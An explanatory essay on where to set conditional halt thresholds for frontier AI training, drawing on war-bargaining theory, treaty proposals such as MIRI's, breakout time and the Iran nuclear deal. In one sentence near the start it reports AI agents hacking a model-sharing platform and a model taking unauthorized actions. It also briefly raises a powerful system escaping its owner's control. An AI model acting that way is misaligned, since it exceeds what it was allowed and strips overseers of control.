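# Setting AI halt thresholds below the level of expected strategic advantage

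## What a halt threshold is and why its position matters

A conditional halt is an agreement to stop some class of AI training if a stated condition comes true. After signing, developers keep training models (programs produced by running a learning procedure on huge amounts of data) until one reaches a level that the parties fixed in advance, called the halt threshold. The finding that a model has reached that level is the trigger, which puts the halt into force. The trigger can come late or by mistake, because a model may pass the threshold months before anyone finds out, or a test may wrongly show that a model has passed it.

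No halt agreement is in force in December 2026, and a halt between states at a level chosen beforehand exists only in proposals. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but Trump used the same talks to warn against regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Companies have paused some training on their own, but only briefly and in response to particular incidents. OpenAI committed to two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and its competitor Anthropic paused some training to improve monitoring, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some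 AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported.

### Capability and compute

A capability threshold is defined by what tests show a model can do. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) uses the example of a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal test would give determined amateurs some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that test, testers use substitutes, most often questions about biology and chemistry that are strictly easier than the feared task. If a model fails these questions, it is probably far from being able to do the task, but passing them doesn't show that it is close. A model can also look weak because the testers prompted it badly, or strong because it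 had memorised similar tasks.

Capability tests need a model to test, and nobody currently knows what a system will be able to do before training it, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out. The same worry underlies *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. Ordinary training leaves copies of the model on many chips, and no developer can prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but any remaining copy can run on a few. A capability threshold set exactly at the dangerous level would therefore trigger the halt only after someone had built a dangerous model. Technical grounds alone make some margin necessary, meaning some distance between the halt threshold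 and the lower edge of the danger or advantage the halt is meant to prevent.

A compute threshold avoids this difficulty because it is defined by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic). A developer can calculate the figure before the run starts, and inspectors can look for the physical chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing and proposed thresholds. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a Biden-era executive order required developers to report training above 10^26. Proposals for international agreements generally go lower, with first thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Most of these figures mark where oversight begins, not where training must stop. One draft treaty, by Tolga Bilge, reserves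 models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibits training outright only above 2.5 × 10^25.

A compute threshold is only loosely tied to capability, which is what matters. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, but this is an observed pattern, not a guarantee, and better data or algorithms change how much capability each FLOP yields. Researchers also disagree about what to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would also include the computation developers later use to refine and run the model.

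### From if-then commitments to a treaty

Conditional halts between states grew out of a scheme for companies. In Karnofsky's formula, if a model has capability X, which he calls a tripwire capability, then the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay releasing or developing the model if necessary. In his example of a model that can give weapons advice, the developer could release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not keep such a model at all, which Karnofsky takes to mean pausing once warning signs appear. The scheme mainly aimed to get the safeguards built in time, with the pause as a fallback.

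Much of the appeal was political. People who think the danger is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, since the sceptics expect it to require little of them beyond testing. By late 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons (helping amateurs, and helping states of moderate means), two concern cyberattacks, one concerns cheap mass persuasion, and one concerns automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. To qualify, a threat had to carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Karnofsky paired the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year.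 If a model does well on these, developers have no practical way to show that it lacks the capability, and he would have them act as though it may well have it.

Karnofsky also allowed for a "buffer", so that the safeguards could be required when tests suggest a model is fairly near a tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. The idea therefore included an early threshold from the beginning, but the reason for it was that tests are crude, not that a government might be unwilling to stop.

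The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, turned the scheme into a treaty proposal. Barten (2024), in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, first published in *Time*, suggested that states including the US and China agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI gets "too close to loss of control". AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would decide what counts as too close. A developer could continue with a general-purpose model by showing that its risk of escaping control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted figure for nuclear reactors.

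The longer version by Scholefield and colleagues combines the two kinds of threshold, using compute to decide which models to audit and a judgement of risk to decide when to halt. The institutes set and revise a compute threshold, and any model trained above it is audited at intervals during development and at the end. If the institutes conclude that the risk is unacceptable, the governments must ensure that development pauses. Testing during training reduces the problem of finding the danger only in a finished model, but can't remove it, because an unfinished model may already be capable enough to be dangerous.

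Advocates say that a conditional treaty solves what *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls "the timing problem". Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and a conditional treaty restricts development only when a serious threat gets too close. This is attractive, at least to anyone who doubts that governments would accept a flat ban now, but whether the treaty works depends on what counts as too close.

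### A reason to stop that is also a prize

The case for halting at the last of Karnofsky's tripwires, a model that can automate AI research, is fairly clear. Such a model could help build successors far more dangerous than itself, and Barnett counts it as catastrophically dangerous for that reason, even if it could do little direct harm. It would also weaken the halt, because limits on what human researchers may work on matter much less once software can do the work.

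*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's current threshold for automated research as a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Such a model would alarm a safety institute, but it would appeal to a finance ministry or general staff in a technological contest because it would double the speed of progress. Barnett expects the incentive to build it to be especially strong, partly because the danger of automated research is harder to see than the danger of a weapon.

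The zone of strategic advantage is the range of capability in which states expect the leader to gain a large and perhaps lasting edge. If a halt threshold sits inside that zone, states are required to stop when they appear to have the most to gain from refusing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, if an institute reported that a model had crossed the threshold, Washington would have to stop just as its lead could become self-reinforcing. Beijing would have to stop while behind and trust that nobody in America was secretly running that model.

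States would not necessarily refuse to halt, because a model that increases the strategic advantage they expect may also increase their fear. Finke argues that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war led states to accept inspections that they might otherwise have thought too costly or too intrusive. Whether states would agree to halt depends mainly on whether fear or expected advantage grows faster as capability rises, which is an open question.

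Experience with companies is not encouraging. Anthropic's earlier policy implied a pause if the company reached a new capability level without the matching safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that it would fall behind developers who did not stop. Williams and Freund report that it also gave a second reason, which was that a threshold that triggers very costly measures gives the company an incentive not to declare that it has reached it. A treaty would bind a state's rivals too, but the state would presumably still be tempted to avoid acknowledging that it had reached its own threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine one "risk line" early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risk and yet late enough for a campaign for global action to have realistic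 prospects.

When Barten's article appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The complaint is that a conditional agreement lets everyone go at full speed up to the threshold, accumulating chips, staff and investors that all depend on development continuing, and then requires them to stop when stopping is hardest. Another reader, commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary of the longer paper, compared the difficulty to climate policy, where large economies have resisted costs they see as disproportionate.

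One reason people give against slowing down, listed in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, is that safety work may go best just before dangerous systems arrive, so the best plan might be to get as close to them as possible and then stop. If so, an early halt would leave researchers studying models too weak to learn much from. But this plan works only if it is possible to stop at the last moment, which the LessWrong reader doubted.

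### Setting the line earlier

The alternative is to put the halt threshold below the zone of strategic advantage. In the research case, that could mean stopping when models are useful assistants to AI researchers but cannot yet replace them. Similarly, Barnett recommends that governments restrain development before anyone builds either a directly catastrophic system or one that can automate AI research, because no indicator will reliably show when the point of no return has been reached. States may give up a modest, uncertain gain more readily than a decisive one. A lower threshold should also reduce the chance of a missed danger, which is a failure to halt when continuing does lead to the feared harm.

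Setting a halt threshold below the level of expected strategic advantage has four drawbacks. The lower the threshold, the weaker the evidence that the danger is real. More of the halts will be false alarms, where continuing would not have led to the feared harm. Opponents will find it easier to call the restriction premature, or a rival's device for holding the leader back. And if the threshold blocks useful models while nothing visibly goes wrong, there will be steady pressure to raise it.

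"Early" can mean early in calendar time, at a low level of capability, or long before the danger. A treaty that took effect next month would be early in calendar time but late in capability if its threshold were so high that nothing stopped for years. Or the parties could agree on a low threshold only after the leading models had passed it.

A threshold set far below dangerous capability may also leave little time before developers can build a dangerous model without crossing it. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train today and the parties set the limit at 10^25, a hundred times lower. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. At a factor of 3, developers could train the dangerous model within the limit after a little more than four years, and at a factor of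 60, after about thirteen months. Finke makes the related point that a cap on computation does not by itself pause progress, so unless the agreement also restrains research, its safety margin shrinks even though the limit stays the same.

The advantage states see within reach depends mostly on AI capability. Whether they could catch a violator depends on time, particularly the breakout time, which is how long a determined violator would need to get from the permitted capability level to the forbidden one.

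## Bargaining models of early and late halts

A state about to become much stronger than its rival can promise not to use its new strength, but the rival has little reason to believe that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. They developed the idea to explain wars, and it is also the main theoretical reason to expect a late halt to fail.

### Promises a stronger state need not keep

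James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle of why states ever fight. War destroys things, so there is nearly always some division of the disputed land or money that both sides would prefer to fighting. If state A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, both do better with any settlement that gives A between 50% and 70%.

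One of Fearon's answers is that power shifts. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from p1 today to p2 tomorrow and stay there. Tomorrow A will demand a share that reflects p2, and B will give in, because by then a war would go worse for it. A would gladly promise to ask for less if that kept B from attacking today, but nobody can hold A to the promise. The most A can do is let B have everything today, and B will still attack if

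δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

Here cB is B's cost of fighting, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state puts on tomorrow's gains relative to today's. B fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept in peacetime once A is stronger. It does so even though nobody in the model is mistaken or lying and B doesn't expect A to attack it later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of war arise from the same condition. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides together would save by not fighting. If both states are patient and war destroys a fraction d of the stakes, this happens when one state's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroyed a fifth of the stakes, the jump would have to exceed 25 percentage points.

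So the speed of a rise in A's chances matters as well as its size. A rise of 50 points spread over ten periods might never meet the condition, whereas the same rise in one period would meet it easily. For AI, a period is perhaps best thought of as the time a rival needs to notice and respond to a change. Rivals can keep adjusting their terms if capability climbs slowly, but they may not get the chance if automated research makes it climb very fast.

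Fearon and Powell were writing about armed attack, but a halt agreement can also fail through theft, sabotage or secret training. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A promise to halt is hard to trust for the same reason even without armed conflict. If a treaty stops the leading state at the edge of the zone of strategic advantage, its rival has to believe that the leader won't resume, even though a few more months of hidden work might put the leader beyond anyone's power to punish.

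Repeated dealing, the usual remedy for mistrust, doesn't help here. It normally works because someone who expects to meet a partner again can threaten to answer cheating with cheating. Fearon compares the situation to that of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate, and a state that has permanently lost to its rival is in much the same position.

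### Limiting the strength before it exists

Fearon noticed that a rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength, and may want to, since this could spare it an attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, developed this idea into a model and proved that if states in the model can bargain over military capabilities as well as the prize, they never go to war, however large or rapid the coming shift in power would have been. One of his examples is Choiseul, the eighteenth-century French minister who kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive strike.

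A halt is a bargain of this sort because it removes the strength, so the rival doesn't have to rely on a promise about how the strong state will behave. The theory is therefore more encouraging than the commitment problem alone would suggest. But Chadefaux also described the cases where such bargains fail, and several of those cases resemble the situation with AI.

Some capabilities can't be divided. A country can't acquire part of its first nuclear weapon, so it may be unable to give up just enough to satisfy a worried neighbour. Powell describes the same problem with territory. States can trade land in small pieces without fighting, but bargaining can fail if one piece, such as a mountain pass, causes a large and sudden shift in the military odds. Nobody knows whether an advance in AI capability could cause a similar shift.

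Other capabilities, such as knowledge and experience, are nearly impossible to hand back. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because intangible strengths usually need material ones to be useful. AI models likewise need chips. Still, declining to train a model is more convincing than promising to delete it. Both difficulties favour an early line, drawn before the lump arrives and before there is a model to delete.

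The remaining difficulty, which favours a higher threshold, is that sources of power are often sources of wealth too. Chadefaux doubts, for instance, that China would slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours. With a lower threshold, ordinary commerce makes up more of what is blocked. In his model, this kind of bargain is especially fragile when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because it is then unwilling to give up present gains for later safety. He suspects that the worst pairing would be an impatient democracy rising against a patient autocracy, though he had no good way to test this.

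### Insurance between rivals

States that don't know which of them will win have another reason to settle early, because they can still insure each other. A homeowner, likewise, can buy insurance against lightning only before it strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the US and China in the period before an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress in which AI improves AI.

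In Forethought's example, each power has 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Each power values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the race is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 to each side, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the winnings would give each side 5,000 units.

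The surplus from a deal is the 10,000 units minus the least that each side would accept instead of racing. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead. The last column below follows from the same formula.

| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Smallest share the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 units | 1% |
| 90% | 6,016 units | about 40% |
| 95% | 3,688 units | about 63% |
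| 99% | 879 units | about 91% |

Waiting therefore tends to reduce the surplus. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will move them to 90–10 in a direction neither side can predict. Both sides know that the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 either way. Forethought proves more generally that if both sides share the same estimate and revise it rationally, the surplus they expect later is never larger than today's. This holds even when one side is already ahead. The leader may then prefer to hold out for better terms, but the laggard can compensate it for settling now out of the surplus that would be lost by waiting.

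The argument depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A government that valued every extra unit equally would see the race as a fair bet, and the surplus would vanish. The argument therefore works only if governments are strongly averse to gambling with their position. That is plausible for a government that fears losing everything, but less so for one that would find second place merely disappointing.

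The bigger gap between this argument and the case for a halt is that Forethought's powers divide the winnings, while a halt on its own produces none. On the same figures, a halt that froze both powers at 10 units would be worth 1 to each, and the race at even odds is worth 2, so both would rather race. They would prefer the halt if racing had a better than even chance of ruining both sides, assuming ruin is only as bad as losing, or a smaller chance if ruin is worse. An agreement on how to share whatever they build after the halt could also change their preference. Shared ignorance is a good reason to negotiate early, but it doesn't show that the parties should agree to a halt.

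Forethought also acknowledges that reputational damage and the threat of sanctions would not deter a state confident of taking nearly everything by breaking the deal. One suggestion is for the two powers to grow at the same pace, so that no single violation is decisive and each can answer small breaches with small penalties. This requires each side to see what the other has, and Forethought concedes that a state might amass the crucial technologies in secret. It rates sharing deals between great powers as the most promising of the early deals it considers and the hardest to bring about.

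Forethought argues against early deals mainly because people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. Someone who signs away a share of the future may later realise that the reasoning was bad from the start, however things turned out. Forethought suggests expiry dates, limits on how much anyone can commit, and clauses that void a deal if a trusted later judgement finds it ill-conceived.

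This worry applies less to a halt than to a permanent division of resources, because governments can lift a halt. A state that stopped too soon would lose some years of progress, a significant loss but a reversible one unless a rival used the time to get ahead. The proposed remedy is more of a problem because, as Forethought points out, when both sides know an agreement is about to lapse, they may race for a strong position in the next negotiation, and the agreement may unravel early. An early halt threshold with a fixed review date would encourage the same behaviour.

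### Whether the race defeats its own purpose

Racing looks much worse if winning is itself dangerous, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. These are the two assumptions behind calls for America to race.

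If both are true, a well-informed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It would be too late to act once the project succeeded, so the rival might attack data centres or chip factories beforehand, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. A system able to overwhelm foreign armies could also overwhelm its owner if the owner lost control of it. If the owner kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over the enemy, even though the project was meant to defend democracy.

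Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs, arranged to match their description, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they believe inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

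The 2 is the crucial number, because a government that thinks winning alone is worth more than the 10 it would get from mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Fearon's work gives some reason to suspect that governments see it this way. He considered a similar model of surprise attack, in which each side would strike only if it expected the other to, and found it farfetched that two states would fail to avoid war if coordination were their only problem, since they could just talk. The US and China have talked about AI without agreeing to halt anything. Katzke and Futerman would presumably reply that leaders have not yet grasped the danger, and they regard political will as a bigger obstacle than inspection. Both explanations fit the facts, but only theirs implies that better information would be enough to produce an agreement.

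Katzke and Futerman's argument also doesn't favour setting the threshold as low as possible. They expect an agreement limited to superintelligence to be workable because such a project would need huge data centres that look unlike ordinary civilian AI, and because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, so inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn other secrets. A threshold low enough to catch everyday commercial models would lose most of the advantages of an agreement limited to superintelligence.

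### What an early line changes for a would-be violator

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the position of the line enters a government's decision. Suppose that complying with a halt is worth 5 to a state. Reaching the strategic advantage in secret is worth 100, and a failed attempt costs 40. If q is the chance of reaching the advantage before others stop it, then defecting is worth

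100q − 40(1 − q)

If the halt threshold is close to the zone, q might be 0.7, and defecting is worth 58, far more than complying. If the threshold is far below it, q might be 0.1, and defecting is worth −26. Defecting and complying are worth the same when q is about 0.32.

The prize is 100 whether the halt is early or late, so a government that obeys an early threshold may want the advantage as much as ever. An early threshold works by giving a violator further to go, which lengthens the breakout time and makes it harder to reach the advantage undetected. It would therefore achieve very little without inspection and someone prepared to act on what inspectors find.

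The size of the advantage still matters. If the advantage were worth 1,000, the break-even chance would fall from 32% to about 4%, so a government that expected total dominance would defect unless it was almost certain to fail. Fear of losing control of the resulting system would make defection less attractive by lowering the value of success.

The figure of 5 for compliance assumes that the rival complies too. Suppose there were a 5% chance that the rival would cheat and win, and that the complying state would then lose 100. Compliance would be worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100, or −0.25. An early line also raises the value of compliance by reducing this chance, so even a state that does not intend to cheat has a reason to want a wide margin.

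### States that see the prize coming

Governments that already expect the zone of strategic advantage to be worth a great deal may refuse an early halt for the same reason they would refuse a late one.

Research on nuclear bargaining offers some support for this objection. *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), by Bas and Coe, models a state that is pursuing nuclear weapons and a rival that wants to stop it. The two are most likely to make a deal early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the programme is close to success. Deals in between are unlikely. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects to be offered one will turn down the early deal and continue its programme. Bas and Coe found that the history of nuclear deals supported these predictions. An earlier model of theirs, in Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), suggests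 that some states invest in a weapons programme as much to get a better deal as to get the weapon.

A second difficulty in the theory is that a threshold can be so early that nobody is alarmed enough to punish a violation. Bas and Coe find that breaking a late deal brings immediate conflict, while breaking an early one brings only sanctions. The calculation above used the same penalty, 40, for both. If the penalty for early cheating were only 5, defecting at q = 0.1 would be worth 5.5, slightly more than complying.

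The nuclear comparison is imperfect because in nuclear cases a stronger state is typically trying to stop a weaker one. The state nearest to a decisive advantage in AI would probably be one of the world's two strongest, and it is hard to see who could credibly threaten it with immediate war. Katzke and Futerman do think China or Russia might risk a limited attack. Late deals may therefore be rarer for AI than they have been for nuclear weapons.

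An early line also doesn't depend on governments being short-sighted. The two powers in Forethought's model look ahead perfectly and still do best by making a deal early, and the would-be violator in the calculation values the prize in full. But the objection does show that, for an early halt to work, governments would have to believe that holding out will not bring them a better offer and that cheating early will hurt them more than a round of sanctions would.

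They would also have to believe that the benefits of compliance will last. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, studied payments to countries that give up nuclear programmes and found that rising states choose not to build when the threat of preventive war is credible. An earlier talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb (Stanford FSI, 2016)*, raised a commitment problem on the paying side. A country that expects to lose the ability to build the weapon knows that its rival will stop making concessions once that happens, so it may build while it can.

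A country that halted AI training early, then let its chips age and its researchers leave, could end up in this position. The natural precaution is to keep enough capacity to restart quickly, but that capacity would raise q, and with it the rival's suspicion.

### A leader that expects to win

The insurance argument assumes that the parties don't know who will win, but the leading country may think it does. In Forethought's example, a leader that puts its chances of winning above 92.5% will reject an even split. At 99%, a deal is still possible in principle, but the leader would keep at least 91% of everything.

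Forethought answers that the terms can be lopsided. This is easy to arrange with resources, which the parties can divide in any proportion, but harder with a halt, where everyone stops at the same threshold. A halt agreement could still favour the leader by letting it keep a larger stock of chips or the models it already has, or by having the laggard make concessions on something else. The laggard might not accept such terms, since they would lock in its disadvantage.

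A leader's chance of winning may also be lower than it looks. Being ahead in training models does not guarantee a decisive advantage, and a rival that sees itself losing may attack or steal the model before the race is over. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers of winning, the relevant chance is that of winning and surviving with the country's institutions intact, which must be lower than the chance of winning alone.

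Even so, the objection succeeds against the insurance argument when a leader is confident. It does less damage to the argument about defection, because q is the chance of getting from a low threshold to the advantage without anyone noticing. A country might be 95% sure of winning an open race and still have a q of only 10%. But if it thinks the open race is going well, a low threshold gives it no reason to sign in the first place.

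### Rivals that disagree about where the zone begins

Powell's and Forethought's models assume that both sides have the same information. Fearon's other explanation for war is that each side often knows things the other doesn't and has reasons to hide them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Russia therefore saw no need to compromise. Japan couldn't correct the mistake, because the Russians would not have believed its claims about the quality of its army, and revealing its plans would have made them less effective. A government with an unexpectedly capable AI model would face a similar choice between proving its strength to rivals and withholding information that could help them counter it.

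Forethought's sharing deal can work even if both powers are fairly overconfident. If each put its own chance of winning at 80%, each would still settle for about 1,585 of the 10,000 units. They would fail to agree only if both were more than about 92.5% sure of winning, because each would then insist on more than half. This assumes the powers are strongly risk-averse. Less risk-averse governments would reach deadlock at much lower levels of confidence.

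Disagreement about where the zone begins is more directly relevant to a halt. Suppose Beijing thinks the advantage begins with models trained on 10^26 FLOP, and Washington thinks it begins at 10^27. They don't need to settle the question to agree on a threshold of 10^25, because it is below both estimates. A late threshold of 5 × 10^26 would look safe to Washington but much too high to Beijing. An early threshold is therefore easier to agree on in one respect, but it would require Washington to give up a wider range of models that it considers harmless.

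A model by Bas and Coe describes a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and waits to attack until the rival seems close to a weapon. The rival's progress depends partly on luck, and so does the state's discovery of it. Sometimes the rival gets the weapon before the state expects it, and sometimes the state may start a war over progress that has not happened. A late halt relies on the same kind of monitoring, so it would be open to both errors.

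An early line leaves more margin for such mistakes, but it can't rule them out. The parties may discover, after a model has given one of them a large edge, that the zone began below their line. By then q is high and the leader's promise to stop has little credibility, so the commitment problem returns in full, even though everyone had thought the treaty's line was early.

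## How far below the advantage a threshold must sit

An early halt needs a numerical threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would cap training compute well below the level of the leading models, because nobody knows where the danger begins. An essay posted online in September 2026, ahead of a summit between Trump and Xi, instead bases the threshold on breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to build something dangerous. It would set the threshold at the highest capability from which that would still take two to three years.

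Both proposals measure the margin between the threshold and dangerous capabilities, but strategic advantage may well begin at a lower capability level, for instance with a model that doubles the speed of research. A threshold with enough margin for safety could therefore still allow models that give a strategic advantage.

### A ceiling below the frontier

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and inspectors monitor them. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. People may keep using any existing model, whatever its size, and post-training it up to that limit.

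MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. It describes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier of the time. Training them took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so both would have exceeded the limit. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

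MIRI set its threshold below models that it did not think were dangerous in the sense that concerned it, because it could not say how far above them the danger was. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in guessing text shrink as training compute grows, but to base a treaty on them, someone would have to translate those errors into real abilities, such as automating research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI concedes that "nobody knows" how much compute is too much, and it calls its ceiling a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

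MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. The analogy is a good argument for braking, but it gives little guidance on where to stop. MIRI accepts that a ceiling set too low would waste a huge amount of value but does not estimate how much, so the choice of 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25 is a matter of judgement. MIRI acknowledges this and describes the figures as a best guess that negotiators could change.

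Ease of detection favours a higher threshold, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000. On the other hand, MIRI thought in 2025 that AI might do frontier research by itself within a couple of years, and that a ban on research would be hard to verify once many people had such systems, which favours a lower threshold. The 10^22 limit is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident.

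The draft also includes a conditional halt. Under the training rules in *Article IV*, the treaty's agency can pause a run in the monitored band, or a whole class of runs, if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. The treaty therefore doesn't have to rely on the compute ceiling alone, at least for runs that developers declare.

### Working back from breakout time

The breakout proposal aims to keep AI at a distance from two dangerous capabilities: improving itself without human help and enabling attacks with biological weapons. It considers how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to reach these capabilities from the models the treaty permits.

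In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to defect, an early threshold worked by lowering q, the chance of reaching the advantage before others stepped in. Breakout time largely determines q. A compute ceiling also affects q, but two treaties with the same ceiling could have very different breakout times if one left far more chips in place.

If other governments need time T to detect and stop a violation, and the estimate of breakout time could be too long by a factor of k, then the estimate must be at least kT. The essay puts T at about a year, partly because many institutions hold their top-level meetings annually, and describes this figure as somewhat arbitrary. If k is 3, the target is three years. With the same error, an agreement designed around a one-year breakout could leave only four months. A two-year target allows for an error of only a factor of two.

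The essay also argues that the last part of the progress toward dangerous AI is the fastest, because better models help build their successors. If each fifth of the way took half as long as the one before, a threshold 80% of the way there would leave about 3% of the total time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a threshold can look comfortably low on a scale of capability and still come late.

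MIRI's figures allow a rough calculation of breakout time under its own treaty. The treaty forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities, and MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. Suppose again that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP. Training it on 16 chips would take 2,000 years, but a government that expelled the inspectors and took over a monitored data centre with 100,000 chips could finish in about 117 days, leaving aside preparation and failed attempts. In that case, a ceiling a thousand times below the dangerous level would have delayed the model by about four months.

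MIRI acknowledges the objection that leaving chips in existence makes breakout too quick, and that a violator might need a decade or more if the world decommissioned its chips and the factories that make them. It chose the milder option of keeping the chips so that people could continue using today's AI, and is optimistic that good verification and a will to enforce would be enough. The breakout proposal would make the number of chips negotiable, suggesting that a treaty permitting a stronger model with N chips might leave about the same breakout time as one permitting a weaker model with 2N.

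### The Iran deal as a pattern

This idea comes from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. There, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. American negotiators had instructions to get it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

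The Iran nuclear deal capped the country's uranium stockpile at 300 kg and its enrichment at 3.67%, against the more than 90% that counts as weapons-grade. It also allowed Iran to enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type. According to the Washington Institute, a bomb takes about 5,000 kg of natural uranium but only 1,750 kg of uranium enriched to 3.9%, and before the deal Iran had 7,154 kg at close to that level, enough for roughly four bombs. The 300 kg it could keep was about a sixth of what one bomb required, so it would have had to enrich most of the rest from natural uranium with far fewer centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) puts the breakout time at two to three months before the negotiations and about a year under the deal.

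As Defense One points out, negotiators could have reached the same breakout time with a bigger stockpile and fewer centrifuges. A similar trade-off could make an AI agreement easier to reach, because a country that cared more about its models than its data centres could give up chips and keep the models.

A long breakout time gives other states a chance to respond, but they must also be willing to. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019. The Iran Primer reports that Iran was then still at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. By December 2020 the breakout time had fallen to three or four months. Other governments therefore had well over a year between the first open breach and a return to something like the old danger, but they did not restore the limits in that time.

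The margin might have shrunk even if everyone had complied. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) obtained details of Iran's long-term plans and estimated that better centrifuges would cut the breakout time to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. But the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* projected that the limits on advanced machines would hold Iran's overall enrichment capacity steady in years 11 to 13. Improving equipment poses the same problem for AI, on a much shorter timescale.

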